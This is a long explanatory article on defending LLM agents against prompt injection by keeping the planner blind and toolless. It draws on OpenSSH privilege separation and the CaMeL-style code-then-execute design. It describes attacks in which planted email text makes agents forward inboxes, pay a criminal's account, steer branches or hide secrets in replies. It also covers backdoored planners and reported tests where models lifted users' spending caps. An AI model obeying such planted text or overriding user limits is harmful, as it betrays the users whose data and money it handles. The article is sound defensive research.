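# Separating planning from perception and action in LLM agents as a safety control

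## What is an agent whose planner neither sees nor acts?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) with tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a bank's payment service, that let it carry out tasks as well as write text. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines it this way: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." In most agents, one model reads whatever comes in, decides what to do next and issues the commands. Since 2023, security researchers have developed designs that divide this work. One model, the planner, turns the user's request into steps, and other components read the emails and web pages and carry out the steps. In the strictest of these designs, the planner receives nothing from the outside world and has no tools. The purpose is to stop strangers from taking control of an agent by putting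 text in front of it.

### The agent loop and its weakness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message. The model then either gives a final answer or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no tool call.

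Anthropic's documentation for its agent software illustrates the same cycle with an example in which a user asks for failing tests to be fixed. The model runs the tests, gets three failures, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again. It could not have determined at the start what to edit. Each decision depends on the previous result, so the loop can handle tasks that nobody could script in advance.

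The weakness is that a tool's output is added to the prompt, where the user's words and a stranger's words form one stretch of text. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) contrasts this with a database, where programmers can make sure that the engine never runs data as a command. An LLM has no such boundary. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything in the prompt, whoever wrote it. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in retrieved material, or mark that material as data. Both methods make the model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, but neither rules it out.

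In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in material an agent reads, intending the agent to obey it as an instruction. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming it after SQL injection, the equivalent attack on databases. Early examples mostly involved people typing tricks into a chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) showed that an attacker needs no access to the chatbot and can leave the text where an application is likely to retrieve it. The paper demonstrated this against Bing's chat, which then ran on GPT-4.

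The amount of damage depends on the agent's tools. An agent with full use of an inbox has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. David C describes the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone with fewer privileges can get it to use its own on their behalf. The problem persists in newer models. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reported on tests of ten frontier models at Cornell Tech and Yale, in which nine bypassed policies that users had set and lifted their spending caps.

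### An invoice from a criminal

Suppose a user types "pay the invoice that arrived by email today", and a criminal wrote the email. An agent running the ordinary loop searches the inbox, and the software appends the email to the prompt. The model then chooses the next call with the criminal's text in its prompt and with access to tools that can send mail and move money.

Two things can now go wrong. The email may contain a planted instruction, such as one to forward the user's other messages to an outside address. If the model complies, the agent takes an action the user never requested. Or the email may contain an invoice with the criminal's account number and no planted instruction. The agent then does what the user asked but pays the wrong person.

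Criminals already use email to try to manipulate both people and AI agents. In October 2026, the email-security company Sublime Security observed an invoice fraud with hidden instructions for email agents. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, reports that the invoices were for around $88,000 and typically went to financial controllers. Earlier that month, Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. Ordinary invoice fraud is much bigger. According to Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, Microsoft found a campaign that used impersonated executives and fabricated email threads in more than a million emails, asking accounts departments for nearly $50,000 each.

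The two failures correspond to the distinction between control flow and data flow, which is used in all the work on these designs. Control flow is which actions run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is how values read at run time reach the arguments of actions and the conditions of branches. Forwarding the inbox changes the control flow, but a payment can go to the criminal's account with the control flow intact, because the data flow carries the false account number into a payment that the user did order. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) makes this point with an almost identical invoice and notes that this kind of attack needs no malicious instruction.

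It also extends beyond account numbers. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Jeong and Xing (2026) planted false data disguised as data an agent trusts without checking, such as a resource's identifier or a message's origin. The method worked against off-the-shelf models and agents.

### Dividing the agent

In a divided agent, the planner is the model that turns the user's request into steps for other components to carry out. For the invoice, the steps might be to find today's email with an invoice attached, get the payee, account number and amount, and then make the payment. An executor, which can be a model or an ordinary program, carries out a step by calling tools. A perception model reads untrusted content and answers questions about it, such as "What is the account number?", but cannot choose actions. A policy gate is a check outside the models that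 allows or refuses each proposed action. For example, it might refuse any payment to an account the user has never paid before.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a formal model of this kind of agent. A trusted planner finalizes the plan before any component reads untrusted content, and a monitor then allows or denies every tool call. Dongol observes that when a separate model does all the reading, an injection can only corrupt an answer. In the hostile invoice example, the corrupted answer could still be the account number.

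A blind planner is one that receives no content from the environment and has no tools of its own. A designer can impose either restriction without the other, though people discussing agent security often treat them as one.

| | The planner's calls take effect directly | Other components carry out the planner's steps |
|---|---|---|
| **The planner sees the environment** | A coding agent that reads files, runs commands and reads the results | An assistant that reads the email and proposes a payment, which a person must approve |
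| **The planner does not see it** | A customer-service model that turns a request into one of a few fixed actions and never receives the results | A model that writes a complete program before anything has been read, for an interpreter to run |

The customer-service model is an example of what Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) call an action selector in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Text in the environment never reaches the model, so it cannot influence it, but the system carries out whatever action the model selects. The privileged model in the "dual-LLM" pattern, which uses tools while a second model without tools does the reading, belongs in the same category.

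By contrast, a planted instruction can completely take over the reasoning of an assistant that must ask permission, and safety then depends on whoever approves its calls. In Anthropic's software, a model whose call is refused receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach, so the approver may see several versions of the same bad request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

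In SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, the planner can neither observe nor act. The software calls the planner once per request, before any tool runs, and the planner writes a single-shot plan, which is a complete plan, including branches, made before any observation. A program then checks the plan and, if it passes, executes it without adding, removing or reordering steps.

Strictly speaking, no LLM acts, even in an ordinary agent loop, because the model outputs text and the surrounding software executes the tool calls. Removing a planner's tools puts another component between its output and any effects, and the benefit depends on what that component does. If an interpreter runs every plan without checking it, the planner has about as much power as before, except that it can no longer revise the plan partway through. A gate that inspects the plan, or an executor that can refuse a step, does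 constrain the planner.

The rule that the planner cannot see is firmer, because ordinary software can enforce it by controlling which text enters the model's prompt, regardless of how the model behaves.

### Three ways to compromise a planner

A compromised planner makes plans that serve an attacker or the planner's own aims. Most of the research addresses compromise through planted text that the planner reads at run time. Keeping the planner from seeing that text blocks this route. If a hostile email never enters the planner's prompt, no wording in the email can add a step to the plan.

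The planner may also receive corrupted input that it is supposed to trust. The isolated planner in *PlanGuard* (2026) receives only the user's instruction and the tool definitions, which is close to the minimum, but either can contain text written by an attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that users sometimes paste text from an attacker's website into their own requests. Tool descriptions often come from third parties, and Girrens and Wang note that a malicious one can bias the planner before any tool has returned a result.

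Stored memory is a third source of such input. In their example, the agent fetches an invoice on Monday and keeps the details, and on Tuesday the user asks it to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the software loads the stored text into Tuesday's planner, any attack in that text reaches the planner through a channel that nobody was treating as hostile. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also describes poisoned memories that carry an attacker's influence from one session to the next. SPA deals with this by showing later planners only a description of what each stored item is, and an optional mode also hides the tool descriptions. Both protections had to be added to the basic design, because keeping fresh tool results away from the planner does not provide either.

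Finally, the fault may lie in the model. Someone may have trained a backdoor into it, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, or its training may have left it with aims that differ from the user's. Such a planner can write a harmful plan without any message from outside. Preventing the planner from seeing outside data might keep a backdoor's trigger away from it if the trigger is in an email, but doesn't help if the trigger is in the user's request or if there is no trigger. Any protection has to come mainly from the planner's inability to act, and so from the executors and gates.

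The formal work mostly leaves out planners that are themselves unsafe. Dongol places tool poisoning and the planner's correctness outside the scope of the proofs, while Girrens and Wang trust the user's request and exclude alignment failures. These limits are reasonable for research on prompt injection, but they mean that a proof or a perfect score against planted text is no evidence about an unsafe planner. The case for separating such a planner from perception and action has to be made on other grounds.

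### Measuring attacks and useful work

Nearly every evaluation measures the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Many of the figures come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment with simulated email, banking, travel and Slack accounts. It pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. One of the banking tasks is to pay a bill stored in a file, and one of the attackers' goals is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. *AgentDojo* measures utility both with and without an attack in progress.

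The two rates do not add up to 100%, because an agent can pay the genuine invoice and also forward the inbox, or do neither. Definitions also vary. Debenedetti and colleagues count a task as solved under attack only if the attack left no side effects, whereas *SecOPD* (2026), a later evaluation on the same benchmark, describes its corresponding figure only as success on the user's task.

An agent can have an attack success rate of zero without being resistant to attacks. In the tests for *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero under its default prompt, but the transcripts showed that it often put off financial actions when it had too little information. The experimenters had to tell it to proceed without asking before the rate was a useful measure of resistance. Their strict count also required the attacker's exact arguments, so they kept a relaxed count that included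 botched attempts.

Low utility under attack can also be misleading. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that in AgentDojo's bill-paying task, the injected text overwrote the bill's details, so even an agent that ignored the attack could not pay the bill.

Evaluating a defence requires measuring both how often attacks succeed and how well the agent works without an attack, as a small test in *aiAuthZ* (2026) illustrates. On 20 banking cases with one fixed attack, two 2026 models had an attack success rate of zero without any added defence. A gate with a strict list of permitted payees could not improve on that, and it cut utility without an attack from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Twenty cases and one stock attack are weak evidence about an attacker who adapts, but a new supplier's invoice calls for the same kind of payment that the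 gate blocked.

The last measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks that at least one of k independent attempts solves. If an agent solves a given task with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is the average of that chance over all tasks. An agent that solves every task half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@3 of 87.5%, while one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest stays at 50% for any k. A rise in pass@k as k increases therefore indicates that some failures come from unreliable planning rather than from tasks the agent cannot solve.

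The measure overstates how well an agent performs when its mistakes are permanent. Somebody has to recognise which attempt succeeded, and a second attempt at paying an invoice does not recover money that the first sent to the wrong account.

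## What has privilege separation achieved in ordinary software?

Programmers were dividing software for safety long before LLM agents existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which apply directly to divided agents. Least privilege means that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone may have misused a privilege. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys held by different people or programs, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise the protected information.

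Privilege separation is easy to confuse with separation of privilege, the principle that an action should need two separate approvals. As programmers now use the term, privilege separation is mainly an application of least privilege. They split one program into parts and give each part only the rights it needs. This split doesn't automatically add a second approval, and neither does an executor that carries out every plan unchecked.

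### How OpenSSH divides a login

OpenSSH is software for logging in to a computer remotely. Its server has to read data from anyone who connects, before it knows who they are. It also needs superuser rights, which give full control of the machine, to use the server's private key and open terminals for users. When a single process did all of this, a programming error in the code that read network data could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

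Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the process that serves each connection in two. A monitor keeps the superuser rights, and an unprivileged child process handles all the network traffic. Until the user has logged in, the child runs under an otherwise unused identity and has access only to an empty directory. For anything that requires privilege, the child must send the monitor a request from a fixed list.

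| What the child needs | What the monitor does | What the child never gets |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters for exchanging encryption keys | Looks them up in a file and returns a suitable set | Access to the file |
| Proof of the server's identity | Signs a summary of the exchange | The server's private key |
| To know whether a user name is valid | Looks it up and stores the name | The password database |
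| To know whether a password is correct | Checks it and returns yes or no | The password database |
| A terminal, once the user has logged in | Creates it and passes over access to it | The right to create terminals |

The monitor also tracks how far the login has progressed. At the start it accepts only the first two requests in the table. After the key exchange it accepts only a user name, and after that only authentication attempts. If the child sends a request that the current stage doesn't permit, the monitor shuts down.

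The monitor determines whether a login has succeeded, so a hijacked child cannot gain access just by reporting success. After a successful login, the child passes on its working data and exits, and the monitor starts a new child with only that user's rights. Someone who hijacks the new child can do only what the user was already allowed to do.

Operating systems already had tools for confining programs from outside, but these could not detect whether a user had logged in, so they had to permit everything a logged-in user might need. A policy gate for an agent has a similar problem if it applies one fixed list of permissions to every task, because the list must cover every action that any task might require, including payments. If the permissions depend on the current task, the gate can refuse payments when the task is to summarise an email.

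### The record since 2003

After Provos and colleagues split OpenSSH into privileged and unprivileged parts, 17,589 of 25,980 lines of code, or about 68%, ran without special privilege. That count includes code from outside libraries, and the share for OpenSSH's own code was 75%. The monitor took up 900 lines. The split changed about 2% of the existing source and added about 3,000 lines. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds, compared with 0.767 before.

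"Preventing Privilege Escalation", a paper on splitting OpenSSH into privileged and unprivileged processes, estimates that the split would stop two thirds of future programming errors from giving an attacker extra privileges. The estimate assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code, and the paper calls it a "back of the envelope analysis". The paper's review of five known flaws is better evidence. Each flaw could have given an attacker superuser rights: an integer overflow in the handling of network packets, an error in the channel code, a fault in the zlib compression library, and bugs in Kerberos ticket passing and challenge-response authentication. The split would have contained all five, including some that the developers did not know about when they designed it. The zlib case is especially useful because an audit of OpenSSH's own source could not have found a fault in an external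 library.

An intruder confined to the child process can still do harm by opening network connections from the machine or using up its resources. Privilege separation also doesn't protect against errors in the privileged code. In 2024 the security firm Qualys disclosed a flaw in OpenSSH that let attackers take full control of a server without logging in. Qualys' *The regreSSHion Bug* describes it as the first of its kind in OpenSSH in nearly two decades. According to the security firm NopSec, this was possible because the flaw affected privileged code that ran outside any sandbox.

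OpenSSH's developers have continued to divide the server. In *release 9.8*, they separated the program that listens for connections from the one that handles each session. According to the release notes, as reproduced by FreeBSD, the listener could become much smaller because it no longer needed to support the SSH protocol. Miller (2024), in *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8?*, described the intended result as processes that inherit no memory from one another and share very little code. In *release 10.0*, the developers moved the user authentication code into its own program.

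Few other projects have adopted privilege separation. In *SoK*, Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024) reviewed 211 research works and 61 deployed systems that divide a program into compartments, meaning parts with different permissions. Among 1,520 popular applications in Debian, a version of Linux, they found no more than 56 such programs. In nearly all the deployed systems, developers had drawn the boundaries by hand and made only two or three compartments. The researchers found documented cases in which the method worked, including some in which OpenSSH's unprivileged compartment contained code-execution flaws. They also found reports of attacks that crossed the interfaces between compartments in OpenSSH, Firefox, Nginx and Chrome.

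### The confused deputy

A privileged component can do harm even if no attacker breaks into it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its use, so staff had given it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

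The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became unsafe when staff gave it the extra permission. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and the company. The compiler could not specify which one it was using for a particular file. A list of forbidden names would have been a poor solution, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to write there.

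His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Customers would pass the compiler a capability for their output file instead of a name. A customer without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so could not pass one to the compiler. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined when a program is free of such attacks, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They related that definition to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted data should not influence trusted results.

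The invoice with the criminal's account number has the same structure. The executor that makes the payment has the user's authority over the bank account, but the destination comes from a stranger's email. Hiding the email from the planner does not help, because the executor is the deputy here. One solution like Hardy's would be to give the executor capabilities only for payees the user has approved. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents generally.

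### Flaws at the boundary

In *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues (2022) built a tool to test how often one part of a divided program can attack another through the interface between them. The tool treats one component as fully under an attacker's control, alters the data that component sends across the boundary, and records whether the component on the other side crashes. They applied it to 25 applications and 36 interfaces, in 39 combinations.

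The researchers traced the tool's 15,371 crashes to 629 distinct flaws. Only three of the 39 combinations had none. In more than three quarters of the combinations, at least one flaw let the hostile component cause improper writes to the other's memory. In every case where the boundary was meant to protect a secret or another sensitive component, at least one flaw allowed reads from arbitrary addresses. The researchers extracted encryption keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, at both boundaries where earlier researchers had proposed isolating it.

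These figures come from adding boundaries to software written as a single trusted program. Most of the interfaces had never been security boundaries, so 629 is not an estimate of the flaws in a design like OpenSSH's. It is still a relevant warning for agents, because many of the email, file and payment tools they use were written for callers acting in good faith. Interfaces designed for untrusted callers can also have flaws. In Nginx, a web server that has long separated its worker processes from a privileged master, the tool found a decade-old, low-impact flaw that let a hijacked worker corrupt the master's memory.

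The number of flaws had almost no correlation with the number of functions in the interface. The Apache web server's interface for add-on modules had only one function but 71 flaws. That function passes each module a structure with more than 75 fields, many of which point to further internal data. The tool found no flaws where a program only sent data to a component and used nothing that came back, as when the `su` command writes to a logging library.

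Bad data also spread beyond the first component that received it. In about a third of the combinations in which the called component was hostile, it could crash more than one other component. Sometimes a trusted component passed corrupted data to another trusted component that had no direct contact with the hostile one. Lefeuvre and colleagues recommend checking data as soon as it crosses a boundary, but acknowledge that the first recipient may lack the information about its meaning needed to do so. An agent's components can likewise pass along a false account number without any of them being able to detect that it is false.

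### How far the comparison with blind planners goes

In an agent, the closest counterpart to OpenSSH's unprivileged child is the perception model, which reads the untrusted content. OpenSSH removes privileges from the child but leaves it exposed to attack, whereas a blind planner still decides what happens and is shielded from the untrusted content.

In their survey, Lefeuvre and colleagues distinguish a sandbox, which restricts an untrusted component to protect the rest of the system, from a safebox, which restricts the rest of the system to protect a trusted component. A planner that cannot see the emails is in a kind of safebox, which is appropriate if the emails are hostile and the planner is trustworthy. If the planner itself may be compromised, it needs a sandbox as well. Lefeuvre and colleagues call this combination mutual distrust, and they note that it generally makes interfaces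 harder and more resource-intensive to secure.

An auditor can read the 900 lines of OpenSSH's monitor and work out what it does with each request, but nobody can do this with a large language model's weights. Removing emails from the model's prompt reduces the opportunities to attack it, but doesn't make the model smaller or easier to inspect. Tests show how it behaves only on the requests the testers tried, so they could easily miss a backdoor whose trigger was not in those requests.

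OpenSSH's programmers wrote the list of permitted requests before any attacker connected, and the same list applies to every login. With a single-shot plan, the planner instead writes a new list of actions for each task. Software can then provide control flow integrity, the guarantee that only actions and branches written in the plan can run. But it enforces a harmful plan just as strictly, so limits on a compromised planner have to come from rules that the planner did not write.

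OpenSSH also restricts the form of messages. Each request to its monitor begins with a length and a number that identifies the request's type, and the monitor has a specific procedure for each permitted type. An LLM planner's output may be a program or a paragraph of English. Lefeuvre and colleagues advise against passing anything across an interface that the recipient cannot safely check, and suggest that if this is unavoidable, the boundary is probably in the wrong place. By that standard, an interface that passes free-form English to an executor with broad permissions is a poor security boundary. An interface that accepts only plans made up of a few named tools, with arguments of fixed types, comes much closer to the standard.

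The monitor's checks are also simpler than those an LLM agent needs. The monitor can compare a password with a stored record, but an agent that receives an invoice has no database of every genuine invoice to check it against.

Some practices from privilege separation carry over to LLM agents. Interfaces should be narrow, measured by how much the sender can control rather than by the number of functions. A compromised planner can do much less harm through an executor that accepts only an approved payee and an amount below a set limit than through one that accepts "deal with this invoice". A component outside the planner should also check every request, using its own records where it can. A planner's message that the user approved a payment is no more reliable than a child process's message that a login succeeded.

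The last practice is not to rely on the sender's good faith. OpenSSH's monitor applies the same rules whether or not an intruder controls the child process. This is useful for agents because nobody can establish a planner's aims by inspecting it. But such rules can only stop harmful requests that differ from legitimate ones in some checkable way, and a payment to a criminal may look exactly like a first payment to a new supplier.

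## How is a task carried out when the planner sees nothing?

A programmer can write `total = price * quantity` without knowing either number. Similarly, a planner can name the contents of an email it hasn't read and write steps that use the name, and other components fill in the value later. Blind planners depend on this technique, although one of its first uses in LLM agents was unrelated to security.

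### Placeholders for results that do not exist yet

In the ordinary agent loop, the software resends the whole prompt, including the results of all earlier steps, every time it queries the model. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) shows that the number of tokens used to resend old steps therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. If each of ten steps adds 500 tokens, the loop sends 22,500 tokens of old steps in total. A system that reads each step only once, at the end, sends 5,000.

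ReWOO gets this saving by planning first. A planner writes the full list of steps and gives each future result a placeholder, such as #E1 or #E2, that later steps can refer to. To find out whether this year's Speaker of the US House is older than last year's, the planner might reserve #E1 for one name and #E2 for the other, then add steps to look up the ages of #E1 and #E2. Executors, called workers in the paper, run the tools and fill in the placeholders. Another model, the solver, then reads the plan and all the results and writes the answer.

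Averaged over six public benchmarks with gpt-3.5-turbo, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct, a standard version of the ordinary loop, and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate. The benchmarks were question-answering tasks, in which a model can often guess in advance what it will need to look up. Xu and colleagues did not consider attackers, and text planted in the evidence could still influence the solver's answer.

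A month earlier, Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had proposed placeholders as a defence against prompt injection. His "privileged" model is the planner and his "quarantined" model is the perception model. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them and runs the tools. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the run goes like this:

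1. The planner asks for the latest email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1.
2. The planner asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the real text into the perception model's prompt and stores the reply as $VAR2.
3. The controller tells the planner that the summary is ready, without showing it.
4. The planner asks the controller to display $VAR2 to the user.

Willison allowed the planner to see the perception model's output in one case, when that model has to choose from a fixed set of categories and the controller has checked that the output is one of them. He still called his solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection is lost if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the planner.

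The pattern has another weakness. The planner might request an email address from a document, store it as a variable and send a message to it without ever reading it. Whoever wrote the document would then have chosen the recipient. In 2025 Google DeepMind published CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), which also tracks where each value came from and where it may go. Willison welcomed it as a fix for the flaw in his proposal.

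### Six patterns and what each lets through

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents*, by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, includes these ideas among six patterns. All six restrict what an agent can do after it has read untrusted input. They differ in which model reads the input and what that model's output can affect.

| Pattern | What reads the untrusted content | What planted text can still change |
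|---|---|---|
| **Action selector** | No model | Nothing about which action runs |
| **Plan-then-execute** | The agent's model, after it has fixed the list of tool calls | Any arguments the plan left blank |
| **Map-reduce** | A separate model for each document, limited to a narrow answer | The answer about that document |
| **Dual LLM** | A perception model without tools | The contents of variables that the planner passes to tools |
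| **Code-then-execute** | Perception models called by a program that the planner wrote | The contents of variables, and which branch of the program runs |
| **Context minimisation** | The agent's model, which reads a possibly hostile request once before software deletes it | The first action, but not the wording of the final reply |

The safety of a plan-then-execute agent depends on how specific its plan is. For the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the plan can fix both tool calls and the recipient's address, and leave only the body of the message blank. Text planted in the calendar could then corrupt the message but not change who receives it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues contrast this with a file assistant whose plan fixes only the commands it will use, `find` and `mv`, which search for files and move them. Planted text could get this assistant to find sensitive files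 and move them to a public network drive using only those two commands.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) notes that an executor can be a short piece of code or a complete agent with its own loop. If it is an agent, text it reads during a step can take over the rest of that step, so the plan constrains only the order of the steps. The paper therefore recommends giving an executor only the tool it needs for the current step. An executor adding up costs, for example, should have the calculator but no means of sending email.

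Map-reduce limits an attack to the document that contains it. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can write a file that tricks the model into answering yes, but could have achieved the same with a fake invoice.

### One run, from request to payment

CaMeL uses the code-then-execute pattern. Its planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python, an interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, and the program can call a perception model like any other function (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

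A run begins when the user's request and descriptions of the tools enter the planner's prompt. These descriptions have to be more detailed than usual, because the planner must write the code that picks out the right field from a tool's output before that output exists. An ordinary agent can look at the output and work out how it is organised. When Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, they had to add the full format of every tool's output to its description to get reasonable utility.

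The planner then writes the program. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo tasks average about 52 lines, with five tool calls and four branches. A shorter plan for the request to pay today's invoice could look like the one below, where a value is trusted if no outsider could have influenced it.

```
request = "Pay the invoice that arrived by email today."     # trusted

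day     = get_date()                                          # trusted
emails  = search_inbox(date=day, has_attachment=True)         # untrusted
invoice = ask_perception_model(                               # untrusted
    "Find the invoice and copy out its details.", emails,
    format={found: yes/no, payee: text, account: text, amount: number})

if not invoice.found:                                         # untrusted condition
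    tell_user("No invoice arrived today.")                    # trusted text
else:
    balance = get_balance("current")                          # trusted
    if invoice.amount > balance:                              # untrusted condition
        tell_user("The invoice is more than your balance.")   # trusted text
    else:
        send_money(source="current",                          # trusted argument
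                   to=invoice.account,                        # untrusted argument
                   amount=invoice.amount)                     # untrusted argument
```

The interpreter runs the program from the top. It searches the inbox and stores the emails in `emails`. It then gives the perception model the question, the emails and the required format, and stores the answer in `invoice`. None of this text goes back to the planner, which wrote `invoice.account` without having an account number in its prompt. If the answer contains an invoice that the balance can cover, the interpreter calls the bank's payment tool with the stored account number and amount.

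The second condition compares a trusted balance with an untrusted amount. The result is untrusted because whoever wrote the invoice can affect it by changing the amount.

Suppose the email contains a planted instruction to forward the user's other messages. The perception model may try to follow it, but that model has no tools, and its output can only fill the four fields. The program has no line that forwards email, so the interpreter never forwards any. However, a criminal's account number would fit the `account` field, and the interpreter would pass it to `send_money`.

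The program passes all of today's emails to the perception model in one call, so a hostile email could change the model's output for a genuine invoice. Calling the model separately for each email, as in map-reduce, would prevent that.

### The control flow guarantee

Let *u* be the user's request, *r* the random choices the model makes while generating text, and *e* the environment, meaning everything outside that the agent might read. Assume that the tool descriptions are fixed in advance. The planner's prompt contains *u* and the descriptions but nothing from *e*, so for any two environments *e* and *e′*:

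plan(*u*, *r*, *e*) = plan(*u*, *r*, *e′*)

If its randomness is fixed, the planner writes the same program whether the inbox is empty or full of attacks. In practice the randomness varies, so the planner may write different programs on different days. But the probability of each program doesn't depend on what the inbox contains, so an attacker cannot use the inbox to make a particular plan more likely.

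The other half of the guarantee comes from the interpreter, which runs only what is in the program. The program has branches, so the actions in a run can still depend on *e*, but they always follow a path that the planner wrote. This property is called control flow integrity. The invoice program has three paths, one ending in a payment and two in different messages to the user. Whatever the email says, its author can only influence which path the interpreter takes.

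This argument depends on ordinary software keeping *e* out of the planner's prompt and running the program faithfully. It does not require any model to resist manipulation, so it holds equally for weak and strong models. It does not show whether the plan is good.

Error handling can weaken the guarantee. If a tool call fails and the software asks the planner for a new plan, that plan depends on *e*, even if the planner learns only that something failed. An attacker who can cause failures then has some influence over what happens next. In SPA, Girrens and Wang avoid this by ending the request after any failure.

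Nikolaou and colleagues let the planner correct its mistakes, but only before any tool has run. Their software converts the planner's program into a finite-state model and checks every path through it against a set of rules. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of that path and tries again. Because the check uses only the program, the corrected plan is still independent of the environment.

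A system called ACE avoids the assumption about tool descriptions because its planner works from descriptions of the tools it needs, without seeing those of the installed tools. Other designs let the planner run more than once. Fides, for example, has the planner produce one step at a time and hides the results of earlier steps behind variables.

*Trident* (2026) proves a stronger result for a planner that works step by step, and checks the proofs in the proof language Lean. The system limits how much information about untrusted content can return to the planner. If the limit is zero, and the randomness and the user's decisions are fixed, an attacker's text cannot change the sequence of calls. A zero limit would rule out even the invoice program's first branch, because whether an invoice has arrived is a fact about untrusted content.

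### What run-time values can still do

A blind planner and a faithful interpreter protect the control flow but not the data flow. In the invoice program, a stranger supplies two of the three arguments to `send_money` and affects both conditions. The stranger could get the perception model to report that no invoice exists, so that a genuine bill goes unpaid. Foerster and colleagues call it "branch steering" when an attacker chooses which of the planner's branches runs.

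A legitimate plan can also leak private information. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an email assistant that a user might ask to answer a stranger's message with the requested information from the user's recent emails. The plan has to give the perception model both the message and the private emails, then send the model's draft to the stranger. A planted instruction could make the model search for something sensitive and hide it in the draft in invisible characters, while the agent still carried out exactly the steps the user requested.

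Dongol's formal model accounts for this by letting the attacker choose how the perception model's answer depends on everything in the query, including secrets. This is a sensible worst case, and it implies that a plan should not pass private data and a stranger's text to the same call unless it is safe for the stranger to see the answer.

### Labels on data and rules on tools

CaMeL addresses part of the data flow problem by labeling each value with where it came from and who may read it. Its designers call these labels capabilities, though not in Hardy's sense. The interpreter labels each newly computed value based on the values that went into it.

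Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule for that tool. In CaMeL, the rule is a short Python function that receives the proposed call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses it. A rule for sending email could refuse any message derived from private data if the recipient is not allowed to read that data. This rule would stop the draft with the hidden characters, because the draft inherits the restrictions on the private emails that the perception model read, even if the interpreter cannot find the secret in the text.

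Payments are harder. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a rule that no plan may send money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. In their notation it is:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "in every state on every path". The invoice program breaks this rule in its last three lines, and the software can detect that before opening any email. The rule would protect the user from the criminal's invoice, but it would also block every honest invoice, because the details of those arrive by email too.

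A more precise rule can treat each argument differently. In an example from *Trident*, a user asks an agent to deal with a caterer's email that includes an invoice. The company has three approved vendors on file. The rule lets the perception model identify which of them sent the email, but the account number has to come from the company's record of that vendor. The amount may come from the invoice, because no trusted record contains it, but the rule allows only one payment, of at most $5,000.

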